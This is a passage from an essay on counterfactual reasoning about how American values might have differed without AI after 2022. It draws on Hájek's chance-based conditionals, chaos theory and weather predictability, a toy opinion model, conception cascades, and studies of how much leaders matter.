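Hájek then points out that almost everything we talk about involves some chance. If you let go of a cup, it would very probably fall, but a gust of wind might lift it or a friend might catch it. He concludes that "the cup would have fallen" is false, as are most of the counterfactuals people state. They would be false even if the laws of nature were deterministic. "If I were in my office, I would be breathing normally" doesn't specify where each air molecule is, and in a few of the possible arrangements,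 all the air would move into one corner.

If this is right, the length of time involved makes no difference to whether a plain "would" claim is true. "Ruth would have held the same opinion a week later" is as false as any claim about what she would have thought in 2052, because she might have changed her mind within the week.

One reply is that what people mean by a counterfactual depends on context, and that ordinary conversation ignores freakish possibilities. On this view, someone who says that the cup would have fallen isn't talking about gusts or friends, so what they say is true. Hájek answers that ignoring a chance doesn't remove it. *Should We Be Skeptics or Contextualists About Counterfactual Conditionals?* surveys the contextualist replies and weighs the drawbacks of contextualism against those of accepting that most counterfactuals are false.

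Another reply is to lower the standard for truth. Hannes Leitgeb counts "if A had happened, C would have happened" as true if the chance of C given A is very high, with the context deciding how high. But combining true claims doesn't always produce a true claim on this view, as the hundred million tosses show. Hájek himself compares "the cup would have fallen" to "France is hexagonal", which is strictly false but close enough to the truth for most purposes.

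The choice between these replies matters less than it seems for long horizons. They all let us say that Ruth would have kept her opinion for a week, because exceptions are rare, but none lets us say how an untossed fair coin would have landed. Speakers can ignore a freak gust, but not half of the possible results. A claim about values that is nearly certain at one week and close to even at thirty years gradually becomes less like the claim about Ruth and more like the one about the coin.

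Some philosophers disagree and think there is a fact about what would have happened even when the outcome is a matter of chance. *Contra counterfactism* (2020) describes an increasingly influential view on which, if someone were to toss a coin 1,000 times, there is a specific number of heads that would come up. Stefánsson (2017) defends the view that counterfactuals are made true by basic facts of this sort, which he calls "counterfacts". If he is right, there is a fact about what Ruth's opinion would be in a 2052 without AI, but we could never know it, because by his own description nobody can observe counterfacts. Hájek objects that the view needs an enormous number of them, one for every possible "if" clause, and presumably more for what each would have been had things gone differently. The dispute makes no practical difference, since anyone asked about the untossed coin would still have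 to answer with a probability.

### "It would probably have happened"

Hájek would replace resemblance between worlds with chance. He asks what the chances were at a *fork time*, a moment shortly but not too shortly before A would have come about. "If A had happened, C would have had probability p" is true when, at the fork time t,

chance of C given A = p.

The plain claim "C would have happened" is true only if p is exactly 1, which is why so few such claims are true. Dorothy Edgington, another philosopher of conditionals, also assesses a counterfactual by the chance that C had, given A, just before A failed to happen.

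Let A be "nobody puts general-purpose AI into public use before the end of 2052", and let C be "more than half of Americans favour assisted dying in 2052". Suppose that in late November 2022 the chance of A was 1% and the chance of A and C together was 0.7%. The chance of C given A is then 0.7 divided by 1, or 70%. A majority is in favour in some histories without AI but not in others, so there is no true answer to whether a majority would have been in favour. But it is true that there would have been a 70% chance of a majority, because this describes how the chances divide among all the histories and doesn't require any one of them to be what would have happened.

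The calculation works only if A had a nonzero chance at the fork. If thirty years without AI were already impossible by November 2022, the formula would divide by zero. If they were only very unlikely, the 70% describes the unusual histories in which AI stayed absent. Moving the fork back to 2012 could make thirty years without AI much more likely, but it would also undo ten years of actual history, much as Elster's railroad question had to start around 1830.

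If the laws of physics are deterministic, it is also unclear what the 70% measures, because those laws and the exact state of the world make a majority in 2052 either certain or impossible. Edgington, whom Hájek quotes, replies that even then "we do not live in a crudely deterministic world". As with the unrolled die, "if you had tossed the coin" is consistent with many exact starting points, some of which lead to heads and others to tails.

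But we still need a reason to weigh those starting points one way rather than another. Henri Poincaré showed that in some games of chance the weighting hardly matters. Suppose a roulette wheel has 36 pockets, alternately red and black, and a croupier's spins send the ball round between 20 and 25 times. That range of five turns covers 180 pockets, so a tiny change in the force of the spin changes the colour. Whether the croupier tends to spin hard or gently, or varies from day to day, the result is red about half the time, because every small part of the range contains as much red as black. If the ball could travel only one or two pockets, the odds would depend entirely on the croupier's habits.

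Park (2025), in the preprint *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, applies this to *chaotic* systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they change the whole outcome. He compares the possible starting points to a cookie full of sprinkles, where the sprinkles are the starting points that lead to a tornado on some later day and the dough is the ones that don't. The two are mixed so finely and evenly that any reasonable weighting of the starting points gives the tornado about the same probability.

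Whether 70% can be a fact about America without AI depends on whether a society is like the wheel. If public opinion in 2052 results from millions of small accidents whose effects mix as finely as the wheel's colours, the odds of a majority could be nearly as objective as the odds of red. If it depends mostly on two or three large, unspecified matters, 70% may only express someone's confidence. Climate researchers can estimate such odds by running a model many times from slightly different starting points, but nobody has a comparable model of a society's values. Frequencies don't help much either, since there is no series of Americas without AI to count. It seems safest to allow that "a majority would have been more likely than not" may be definitely true or false, but to doubt that there is a fact that makes the odds 70% rather than 65%.

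### Chance and a vague "if"

A vague "if" clause is a different problem, and confusing the two leads to bad answers. Suppose that the chance of a majority in 2052 would be 50% if governments had banned general-purpose AI, and 80% if the technique had stopped improving. Someone who asks about "a world without AI" hasn't said which they mean. The 70% chance is correct if the ban gets a weight of one third and the failed technique two thirds, since 50 × ⅓ + 80 × ⅔ = 70. Hájek's formula gives those weights if the chances of the two in November 2022 were in that ratio. If the person meant a ban, the answer is 50%.

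People can remove this vagueness by saying what they mean, for instance "if every government had banned it in December 2022". That changes the probability from 70% to 50% but doesn't settle whether there would have been a majority. Even a perfectly precise "if" clause would leave the outcome open if the laws of nature are chancy. Hendrickson (2012) calls the choice of what to imagine the "problem of selecting antecedent scenarios". He considers it essential to real counterfactual reasoning and argues that the main theories, including Lewis's and Stalnaker's, can't solve it.

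Hájek has a useful test for claims with a loose "if" clause, which is whether they hold in every case the clause covers. "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" sounds false, even if we are far more likely to visit Rome, because it fails for Baghdad. Similarly, anyone who says that a majority would have favoured assisted dying without AI has to be ready to defend the claim both for a world where AI was banned and for one where the technique behind it failed. If the claim holds only where the technique failed, they should say so.

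### Did the butterfly cause the tornado?

People often want to know what AI caused rather than what would have happened without it. Park argues that in chaotic systems, questions about causes can also lack an answer. In his example, a butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil, and some weeks later a tornado occurs in Texas. If the butterfly had not flapped, all the later weather would have been different. A tornado at any particular place and hour is very unlikely, so this one would very probably not have occurred, and in that sense it depends on the flap.

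But the chance of a tornado there is the same with or without the flap. By that date, both starting conditions lead to every kind of weather in almost the same proportions. Park says changing almost anything in the distant past re-rolls the dice for the present without loading them. He contrasts this with a man who sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down. The sneeze doesn't alter the chance of a tornado either, but only because nothing about the sneeze could have prevented the tornado.

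Philosophers' theories of causation differ on whether the butterfly's flap caused the tornado. If a cause has to make its effect more likely, the flap didn't cause it. If it is enough that the effect would probably not have happened otherwise, the flap did cause it, and so did almost every other small disturbance that day. Park thinks the theories differ because "cause" normally covers both ideas. We mostly notice and use causes that change things predictably, and for those the two ideas rarely give different answers. Over a long time in a chaotic system they do, and he concludes that "cause" has no settled meaning there. On his view, it is neither correct nor incorrect to say that the butterfly caused the tornado.

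This is a new argument in a preprint, and not everyone would put it that way. In the Aeon essay *Chaos and cause*, Van Aken says that the answer depends on whether we take the perspective of physics or of human agency. In *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2026) argue more generally that our causal concepts become unsuitable where the world lacks the structure that normally makes them work. But Park's two facts about the butterfly don't depend on what we call a cause, and they matter for AI if societies are at all like the weather.

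Suppose a woman born in 2010 becomes president in 2052. Without ChatGPT she very probably would not have, because any particular person is unlikely to become president and thirty years of different events would have brought other people forward. For the same reason, she might well not have won if a bus in Columbus had been on time one day in December 2022 instead of forty seconds late. So the fact that she wouldn't have won without ChatGPT doesn't show that AI loaded the dice, as in Weber's comparison. To show that, someone would need evidence that AI made a president with her views more likely.

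## The mathematics of diverging histories

Park's argument about the butterfly applies to societies only if small differences in them grow rather than fade. The mathematics of simpler systems helps clarify what we would need to know to find out how fast such differences grow.

### How long a prediction lasts

A system has *sensitive dependence* if tiny changes in its starting state grow into large differences later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives a strong version, the usual mark of chaos, in which histories that start close to almost any given state move apart exponentially. The gap between them grows by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Chaotic systems are still deterministic, meaning exactly the same starting state always leads to the same history.

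The logistic map, one of the encyclopedia's examples, is a simple rule with no randomness. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to the result, and so on. If we start from 0.3 and from 0.300001, the results are still close after ten steps (0.0434 and 0.0430) but far apart after twenty (0.942 and 0.033).

To find out how long a prediction lasts, we need three quantities:

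- δ is the difference between the two histories at the start.
- Δ is the difference at which one history stops being a useful guide to the other.
- λ is the rate at which the difference grows, which mathematicians call the *Lyapunov exponent*.

After a time t, the difference has grown to δe^(λt). The prediction fails at the time T when this reaches Δ, so δe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

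T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The difference doubles every (ln 2)/λ units of time, so T is this doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings from δ to Δ. In the logistic map, the difference doubles about once a step on average, so a difference of one millionth takes about twenty steps to become large.

Suppose that errors in some system double every two days, and that our first measurement is wrong by one millionth of the full scale. A million is about 2²⁰, so the error grows as large as the full scale after about twenty doublings, or 40 days. Making the measurement a thousand times more accurate gains us only about ten more doublings, or 20 days. To predict a year ahead, we would need an initial error of about one part in 10⁵⁵.

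A forecaster uses δ for measurement error, but in a counterfactual it can be the range of starting states that the "if" clause allows, for example with the bus in Columbus on time or late. The same formula then gives how long the histories that fit the clause agree. After that, the question has no determinate answer.

The growth also has to stop eventually because, as the encyclopedia points out, two histories can't move apart forever in a system that stays within bounds. Once the difference fills the available range, the histories are about as unlike as two picked at random, and waiting longer doesn't make them more different.

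### A limit that no measurement can extend

The formula allows us to predict as far ahead as we like if we can make the first error small enough. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some systems can't be predicted beyond a fixed time, however small the first error is. In the abstract of his paper, quoted in Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, he suggested that two nearly identical states of such a system would end up "differing as greatly as randomly chosen states" within that time.

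The reason is that weather happens on many scales at once. An error about a single cloud grows much faster than an error about a storm a thousand kilometres wide, and errors spread from small scales to larger ones. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* gives these as the two assumptions behind Lorenz's limit. Measuring the atmosphere in finer detail removes errors at one scale, but smaller errors remain, and they grow faster still.

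*The Real Butterfly Effect* (2020), a post by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder on the blog Backreaction, illustrates this with a sum. Suppose a coarse network of weather stations allows a five-day forecast. A finer network adds two and a half days, a still finer one a day and a quarter, and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before. The total approaches ten days but never reaches it, however many stations we build.

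More generally, if the coarse network gives T₀ days and each improvement adds a fraction r of the previous gain, the limit is T₀/(1 − r). With r = ½, this is twice T₀. If r were 1, every improvement would add the same number of days and there would be no limit, as in the first formula. The two kinds of system therefore differ in whether errors grow faster on smaller scales.

Lorenz also suggested that observers couldn't distinguish such a system from a truly random one, even though its equations are deterministic. This bears on Edgington's reply about determinism. If societies had a limit of this kind, deterministic laws would hardly make a long-range counterfactual more definite, since even slight vagueness in the starting state would allow the whole range of outcomes.

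The real atmosphere may not have this property. Critics object that Lorenz's model combined equations for a two-dimensional fluid with a pattern of turbulence that doesn't suit them. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) say it is still an open question whether the standard equations of fluid motion imply a finite limit, but they find evidence for something very close to one in simulated atmospheres and actual forecasts. They add that the effect comes and goes, so some days' weather is easier to predict than others'.

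The evidence also concerns disturbances much larger than an insect. A letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* argues that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules would smooth out such a small movement of air before it could spread. The letter notes that this is compatible with sensitive dependence. Some disturbances may be too small to matter while slightly larger ones still have large effects.

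### The current limit for weather

The two-week estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

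Later estimates are a little longer. Research reviewed by Vonich and Hakim suggests that forecasts for the middle latitudes would be useful for about 15 days if starting errors were ten times smaller. Experiments comparing nearly identical runs of detailed models found a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Forecasts averaged over an ensemble of runs can keep some skill for about 23 days because random errors partly cancel.

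Vonich and Hakim claim a much longer limit. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model that learned to forecast from past weather data instead of solving the equations of physics. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases they adjusted the starting state to fit the next 32 days of weather. These forecasts still had some skill after 33 days, and by the usual standard they were useful for 27.5 days.

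Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the later weather to find the right starting state. Some of the improvement came from correcting GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim also measure something different from what Lorenz measured. Their limit is the time after which adjusting the starting state no longer improves the forecast. Someone interested in counterfactuals needs to know how long two almost identical atmospheres stay alike. Finding a starting state that leads GraphCast to the right weather doesn't show that, because a slightly different state might have led to different weather. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from pairs of nearly identical states, the differences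 soon began to double about once a day, and they kept doubling until they levelled off.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that machine-learning models forecast the weather so well because their training data leave out the small, fast movements in which errors grow quickest. In their account, the models still learn the average effect of those movements on large weather patterns, but without the errors that come with them.

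Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. In the 24-hour version, tiny differences at the start grew slowly, and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version contains more of the fast movements. Tiny differences grew rapidly in it, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

They found the same pattern in a simplified system that Lorenz invented, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than models given the full data. Their errors also grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the system itself.

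So slow error growth in a machine-learning model is weak evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim, however, think the simplest explanation of their result is that small-scale errors hardly affect large weather patterns, and that the real atmosphere is predictable for at least thirty days. They may be right, but their experiment can't distinguish this from selecting, with hindsight, the one path that happened to match. The better-supported estimate is still that two real atmospheres that start almost alike would stay similar for two to three weeks.

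This disagreement matters little for questions about values. Whether the limit is fifteen days or sixty, the weather in different histories without ChatGPT would have had only the season and the climate in common by the spring of 2023.

### Why climate is different

Weather is the state of the atmosphere on a particular day, and climate is the pattern of weather over many years. Averages are easier to predict than particular days. By 2013, forecasters at ECMWF, the European weather centre, could predict the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of rain and wind that travels eastward around the tropics, about 27 days ahead. They could predict monthly average sea temperatures connected with El Niño several months ahead.

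The logistic map also has a climate. If we know the starting number to only six decimal places, we can't predict the thousandth step. But from almost every starting number, about a third of the steps in the long run give a result above 0.75, and about a tenth give one above 0.975. If we replace the 4 in the rule with 3.9, the sequence is just as hard to predict, but no step can give more than 0.975, because that is the maximum of 3.9x(1 − x), reached when x is one half. We can therefore be certain of one effect of the change even though we can't predict the individual steps far ahead.

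Adding greenhouse gases is like changing the 4, while a butterfly flapping its wings is like changing the sixth decimal place of x. Climate scientists separate the two effects by running the same model many times. Probably the best-known set of runs is the Community Earth System Model Large Ensemble, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. Its designers simulated the climate from 1920 to 2100 dozens of times. They gave every run the same greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and sunlight, and changed only the starting air temperature, by about a hundredth of a trillionth of a degree.

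Within weeks the runs had different weather. After several decades, the planet as a whole had still warmed by nearly the same amount across the runs, but particular regions had not. Over the same fifty years, winters in parts of North America warmed strongly in some runs and hardly warmed or even cooled in others. These differences came entirely from the tiny initial ones, since everything else was the same. So even a fifty-year trend can depend on chance in one region while being almost fixed for the whole world.

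Climate scientists use the same method to define a world without added greenhouse gases. They run a model many times with the gases at their pre-industrial level, and the collection of runs represents that world. In an invented example, a city has a summer as hot as its last one in 1% of the years in those runs and in 5% of the years in runs with today's level. The scientists can then say that the added gases made such a summer five times as likely. They don't need to know how hot last summer would have been without the added gases, and the method can't determine it.

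This closely resembles Hájek's way of replacing "would have happened" with a probability, and it is an attractive model for questions about AI. But it works partly because climate models mostly leave people out. The scientists remove only the gases and keep the cities where they are, much as Fogel removed railroads from 1890 without moving the towns. We can't remove AI and hold people fixed in the same way, because we want to know how their values would differ.

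### A toy model of opinion

We can still use the comparison between the AI effect and the spread. The model below illustrates it with invented numbers. It starts with many histories without AI, in all of which 70% of Americans favour assisted dying at the end of November 2022. Each year, the percentage in each history moves up or down by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 point. These changes are independent from year to year.

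If the shocks never fade, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. After t years the variance is t, so the spread is √t points, which is 5 points after 25 years and 10 after 100.

Now suppose something pulls opinion back toward 70%, so that a tenth of any deviation fades each year. A deviation that begins the year at 10 points shrinks to 9 before the next shock arrives. If V is this year's variance, next year's is 0.81V + 1, because 0.9 squared is 0.81. The variance levels off at 1/0.19, or about 5.3, which gives a spread of about 2.3 points. The spread is nearly that large after ten years.

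Suppose AI raises support by 5 points on average at every date. The table shows the spread in both versions and the chance that a randomly chosen history with AI has higher support than a randomly chosen one without it.

| Horizon | Spread if shocks last | Chance the AI history is higher | Spread if a tenth fades yearly | Chance the AI history is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (2023) | 1.0 points | over 99% | 1.0 points | over 99% |
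| 5 years (2027) | 2.2 points | 94% | 1.9 points | 97% |
| 30 years (2052) | 5.5 points | 74% | 2.3 points | 94% |
| 100 years (2122) | 10.0 points | 64% | 2.3 points | 94% |

If shocks last, the AI effect is as large as the spread between histories after 25 years and half as large as the spread after 100. Someone who could run 200 histories with AI and 200 without it would still usually find the average effect to within about a point, but we can observe only one history.

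If shocks last, support in 2122 is between 50% and 90% in about 95% of histories, so even a majority is slightly in doubt. If a tenth of each shock's remaining effect fades each year, support is between about 65% and 75% in 95% of histories at any date after about the first decade, and a majority is practically certain.

A constant effect of 5 points is a doubtful assumption, because it would be strange for AI to change opinion that much in its first year and then never again. Suppose instead that AI adds 0.2 points every year and that nothing fades. After 25 years the effect and the spread are both 5 points, as before. After 100 years the effect is 20 points but the spread is only 10, because the effect grows in proportion to time and the spread in proportion to the square root of time. In that case AI's influence becomes easier to see over longer periods, at least until the percentage approaches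 100.

The opposite happens if AI pushes opinion once and a tenth of the remaining effect fades each year. A push of 5 points shrinks to about 3 after five years and to 0.2 after thirty, far below the spread of 2.3. So we need to know both how hard AI pushes at first and whether it keeps pushing.

Path dependence can make the calmer version misleading. Suppose an early court ruling sends half of the histories towards 60% and the other half towards 80%, and each then fluctuates around its own level with a spread of 2.3 points. Opinion is then steady within every history, yet the spread across all of them is more than 10 points.

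### Historians and chaos theory

Contributors to the journal *History and Theory* disputed in the 1990s whether any of this mathematics applies to history. The dispute began with two articles from 1991, whose arguments appear in Boyle's *Volume 30*. George Reisch was responding to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who had proposed that historians explain an event by deriving it from general laws and earlier conditions. Reisch thought this could never work over long periods, because the laws governing history would be chaotic and nobody could know the earlier conditions exactly enough.

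He added that the difficulty shrinks when historians divide a long period into short scenes and explain them one at a time. The resulting explanation has the form of a story, which is how historians already write. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey argued that in history, as in chaotic equations, a large result needn't have a large cause, and that this makes it hard even to tell the story of what happened.

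Reisch's point about scenes also explains why errors build up in a counterfactual history. A historian of the actual past can check the records at the start of every scene, just as a forecaster begins each morning with new measurements, so the error from one scene doesn't carry over into the next. But a history without AI has no records after November 2022. Anyone telling that history has to begin the second scene from a guess about how the first one ended, so the errors accumulate as they do in a single long forecast.

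Paul Roth and Thomas Ryckman replied in 1995, in a forum that Boyle's *Volume 34* summarises. They argued that the analogy between history and chaos theory does not hold up. They said its promised benefits were "either fantastic or, at best, an extremely loose heuristic", and that it tempted historians to use terms that have a precise meaning only in mathematics. Reisch answered that their objections, if sound, would also rule out explanations that borrow ideas from non-chaotic science. Michael Shermer defended a chaotic model of historical sequences.

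Roth and Ryckman have the stronger argument about calculation. To use the formula for T, we would need a list of the quantities that make up the state of a society, equations for how they change, and a measured value of λ. Nobody has any of these. If differences between societies doubled every two days, a difference of one millionth would become large in 40 days. If they doubled every ten years, it would take 200 years. (Roughly) Daily quotes an essay by Brian Klaas that compares the social world with Lorenz's weather, where even an error of a trillionth of a percentage point "would eventually" make prediction futile, but we have no idea how long that would take for a society.

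Gablankowski (2006), in *Chaos i historia*, judged that attempts to join chaos theory and history had produced nothing, though he thought historians might still use the theory to analyse causes. Harley, in *History lessons*, used the mathematics to argue that history can sometimes reach similar outcomes from different starting points, which he called a "dynamic historical attractor". His main example was the origin of the First World War. In a chaotic system, an attractor is the set of states that histories settle into, and it can fix the general pattern while leaving the details open, as a climate does. But historians who write about attractors have no equations for them, and neither do those who write about the butterfly effect.

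### Spread without chaos

Histories can diverge without being chaotic in the mathematical sense, though. The toy model isn't chaotic. If two of its histories begin one point apart and receive the same shocks, they stay one point apart or move closer together. Its histories diverge because they receive different shocks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, unpredictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for chaos.

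The shocks could come from quantum events or from the weather, which is chaotic whether or not societies are. Weather can affect when a couple conceives a child, a small change with lasting effects. For such accidents to change a whole society, something has to amplify them. Elections and imitation can both do this. In an election, a few hundred votes can decide who governs, and the government then makes laws for everyone.

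Suppose a new profession begins with two members, one in favour of some practice and one against it. Each newcomer asks one existing member, chosen at random, and adopts that person's view. The share in favour moves a great deal at first, because each newcomer is a large part of a small group, and settles down as the group grows. It is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. This variation arises without any chaotic equation, and the profession looks stable after the first few hundred newcomers.

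If the profession starts instead with fifty members on each side, the spread is only about 5 points. Accidents of imitation therefore matter most while few people have taken a position. By 2022 millions of Americans already had a view on assisted dying, so this process alone would barely have moved the national percentage. It could have influenced opinion much more on moral questions that hardly anyone had yet considered.

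## From small events to different people and leaders

Of the ways a small accident might change a society, the easiest to trace is through its effect on who is conceived. Suppose a man on the late bus in Columbus, whose wife hopes to have a baby, gets home forty seconds later than he otherwise would have. The rest of the evening runs slightly late, and that night they conceive a child. Had the bus been on time, they might well have conceived too, but almost certainly a different child. Gregory Lewis explains why in *How fragile was history?* A genetically different egg is released every month or so, and any of about 100 million genetically distinct sperm could fertilize it. The hour, the temperature and the time since the couple last had sex can all change which sperm reaches the egg.

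If a disturbance shuffles the sperm thoroughly, the one that originally fertilized the egg has about a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so again. Roughly 130 million babies are born worldwide each year. So even if every couple still conceived in the same month, with the same egg, we should expect only one or two of a year's babies to come from the same sperm and egg in both histories.

The different child then changes other people's timing. She cries on different nights, passes different colds to different families, and twenty-five years later marries a man who married someone else in the other history. Gregory Lewis stresses that her influence extends beyond her own descendants, because anyone whose day she alters even slightly may conceive at a different moment. He suggests that none of us would be here if Genghis Khan's parents had put off sex from one night until the next morning. The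 weather spreads these changes faster, since within weeks it would differ everywhere, including in places with no connection to Columbus.

Philosophers had already used the same biology for other purposes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit defended what he called the *time-dependence claim*, that you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived a child when they conceived you. He also gave a more cautious version, allowing a month either way, since by then at least the egg would be different. He asked how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or motor cars. Presumably none of us could, since railways changed where people lived, whom they met and what time they got home.

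James Lenman used such cascades in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) to attack the view that we should always do whatever has the best consequences. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who takes pity on a pregnant woman and spares her, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argues that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so we have hardly any idea which acts turn out best. A reader of *How fragile was history?* gave a common reply, that a completely unpredictable effect on who is born shouldn't influence our decisions. That may be enough for the bandit to decide what to do, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what Germany would have been like in 1933 if he had killed her.

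### Who would still exist

A couple who conceived at the end of November 2022 would have their baby around the end of August 2023. Everyone born before then exists in both of our histories, with ChatGPT and without it. The change isn't quite sudden, because in December 2022 nothing may yet have disturbed a couple in a remote village. By the spring the weather would have reached them, and from about the start of 2024 practically every newborn is somebody who doesn't exist in the other history. (An embryo that a clinic froze before the divergence is an exception. It could become the same child many years later.)

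The world's population reached 8 billion on 15 November 2022, two weeks before the divergence point, according to the United Nations date given in DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025). StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which also uses UN data, projects that it will pass 9 billion by 2037 and reach 10 billion by 2058, which suggests about 9.75 billion in late 2052. The table combines these totals with two rough assumptions that come from neither source: 130 million people are born each year, and about 5% of the children and young adults die before the date in question.

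| Date (end of November) | People conceived after the divergence | Their share of the world's population | Adults who exist in both histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | babies under about 3 months | 0.4% | all |
| 2027 | children under about 4 | 6% | all |
| 2052 | everyone under about 29 | 37% | about 80% |
| 2122 | everyone under about 99 | nearly 100% | a few very old people |

So even after thirty years, about four in five adults are people who were already alive or in the womb when the histories diverged. By the same arithmetic, people conceived later become a majority of the world's adults only in the 2070s, assuming the population is then near the peak of about 10.3 billion that the United Nations (2024) expects in the mid-2080s. If nobody lives longer than the record of 122 years, the last person common to both histories dies around 2145.

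These dates make the conception argument less important for the near future. A baby born in September 2023 can't vote for an American president until 2044 and can't become one until the election of 2060. The invented president of 2052, who was born in 2010, therefore exists in both histories, though without ChatGPT she might be a dentist instead. Until about the middle of the century, the politicians, judges and preachers in both histories come from the same group of people, whose lives go differently in each.

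Suppose Ruth Adler had a son in 2020 and, in the history with ChatGPT, a daughter in 2025. Her son also exists in the histories without ChatGPT, though he has different friends and perhaps different opinions. Her daughter doesn't exist in those histories, where Ruth might have had another daughter, a second son or no more children. It makes no sense to compare the daughter's values in 2052 with those she would have had without AI, because she isn't in any of the eligible histories. This is a simpler problem than the indeterminacy in Ruth's own case, where the eligible histories differ in what she thinks.

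### Would the averages change?

A demographer could accept all of this and still expect a survey of the replacement children to give much the same result, because they have the same parents, grow up in the same towns and inherit genes from the same pool.

Readers of *How fragile was history?* argued about how closely such a replacement would resemble the original. One thought swapping one child for another changes less than it seems to if the traits that matter in practice are highly heritable. Another answered that siblings turn out quite differently, and that half the time the replacement would not be the same sex. A third reader thought siblings were a misleading guide, because they are also born at different times, have different positions in the family and may exaggerate their differences, none of which applies to two children who might have been born in the same week.

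For a large population, though, the resemblance hardly matters. Suppose N young adults in one history correspond to N different young adults in the other, and each of them independently has a 70% chance of favouring assisted dying. The typical difference between the two groups' percentages is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / N).

For the twenty young nurses in a small hospital, this is about 14 percentage points. For 40 million people, roughly the number of young American adults who would be in this position in 2052, it is 0.01 points. If the opinions of each original and replacement have a correlation of 0.5, the difference falls to 0.007 points, though even 0.01 is far too small for any survey to detect. Swapping individuals can't by itself produce a spread of five points in national opinion, or even half a point.

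I think this objection succeeds against anyone who infers "different values" directly from "different people". But the calculation assumes that everyone has the same 70% chance in both histories, and that chance depends on the laws, churches, schools and arguments people grow up with. If changes in these lower the chance to 60%, the average falls by ten points, however many people we count. The remaining question is whether a few individuals can change such conditions for everybody else.

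### People who don't average out

Harley describes an "inertial" view of history, on which small events can't change its broad course. On this view, if Hitler's parents had never met, Germany would still have ended up under a dictator in roughly the same years. Harley also cites John Stuart Mill, who held the contrary view that Protestantism would most likely have died out in England if Queen Mary had lived longer or Queen Elizabeth had died. If Mill was right, the religious beliefs of millions of people depended on the health of two women. They also depended on chance at conception, since Henry VIII broke with Rome partly because his first wife had given him a surviving daughter but no surviving son.

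Hereditary monarchy lets researchers study such accidents across many reigns. In *Queens*, Dube and Harish (2020) studied European rulers from the fifteenth to the twentieth century. To separate the effect of having a queen from other conditions in the country, they used the sex of earlier monarchs' firstborn children and whether those monarchs had a sister. States were at war more under queens than under kings. Because a child's sex depends on which sperm fertilizes the egg, this is about as close as anyone has come to tracing a country's wars back to chance at conception.

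In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer studied 339 rulers of 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800 to test whether a monarch's ability mattered. Able rulers might have inherited thriving countries, so they used differences in inbreeding, which lowered rulers' ability without anybody intending it. Carlos II of Spain, for example, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister, because his parents were uncle and niece and their ancestors had also married relatives. They estimate that a ruler whose ability was one standard deviation higher expanded the state's territory by 16% and its urban population by 14%. Ability made almost no difference where a parliament or similar body limited the ruler's power.

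### When leaders die by chance

Modern leaders are harder to study, because voters and plotters often remove them when the economy is doing badly. If growth changes around the time a new leader takes over, it may have caused the change of leader, or both may have had a common cause. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying only leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and included 57 deaths they could use. Heart disease was the most common cause, but several leaders died in plane crashes, and the prime minister of what is now Sri Lanka died after a horse threw him.

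For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They tested whether growth changed, in either direction, by more than it usually does in the same country, because the death of a good leader should lower growth and the death of a bad one should raise it.

Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. By chance alone, the difference between two five-year averages would have a variance of 2 × 6²/5 = 14.4. Around the deaths, the variance was 31% higher than that, an excess of about 4.5. Each comparison involves two leaders, so each leader contributes about 2.25, whose square root is 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. This assumes that successive leaders are no more alike than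 two leaders picked at random. If they are more alike, the true effect is larger.

The effect came from autocracies. Across 29 autocrats' deaths, it was about 2.1 percentage points a year, enough to leave a country about 23% richer after ten years. The deaths of 22 democratic leaders made no detectable difference. In Mozambique, which Jones and Olken chose as one of their more dramatic cases, income per head shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and grew by 2.4% a year afterwards. Inflation also changed after autocrats died. Jones and Olken found no change in wars, but wars are rare enough that a sample of 57 deaths could easily be too small to show one.

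The average change in growth across all 57 deaths was close to zero. In the terms used for AI, chance deaths widened the spread between possible histories but did not change their average.

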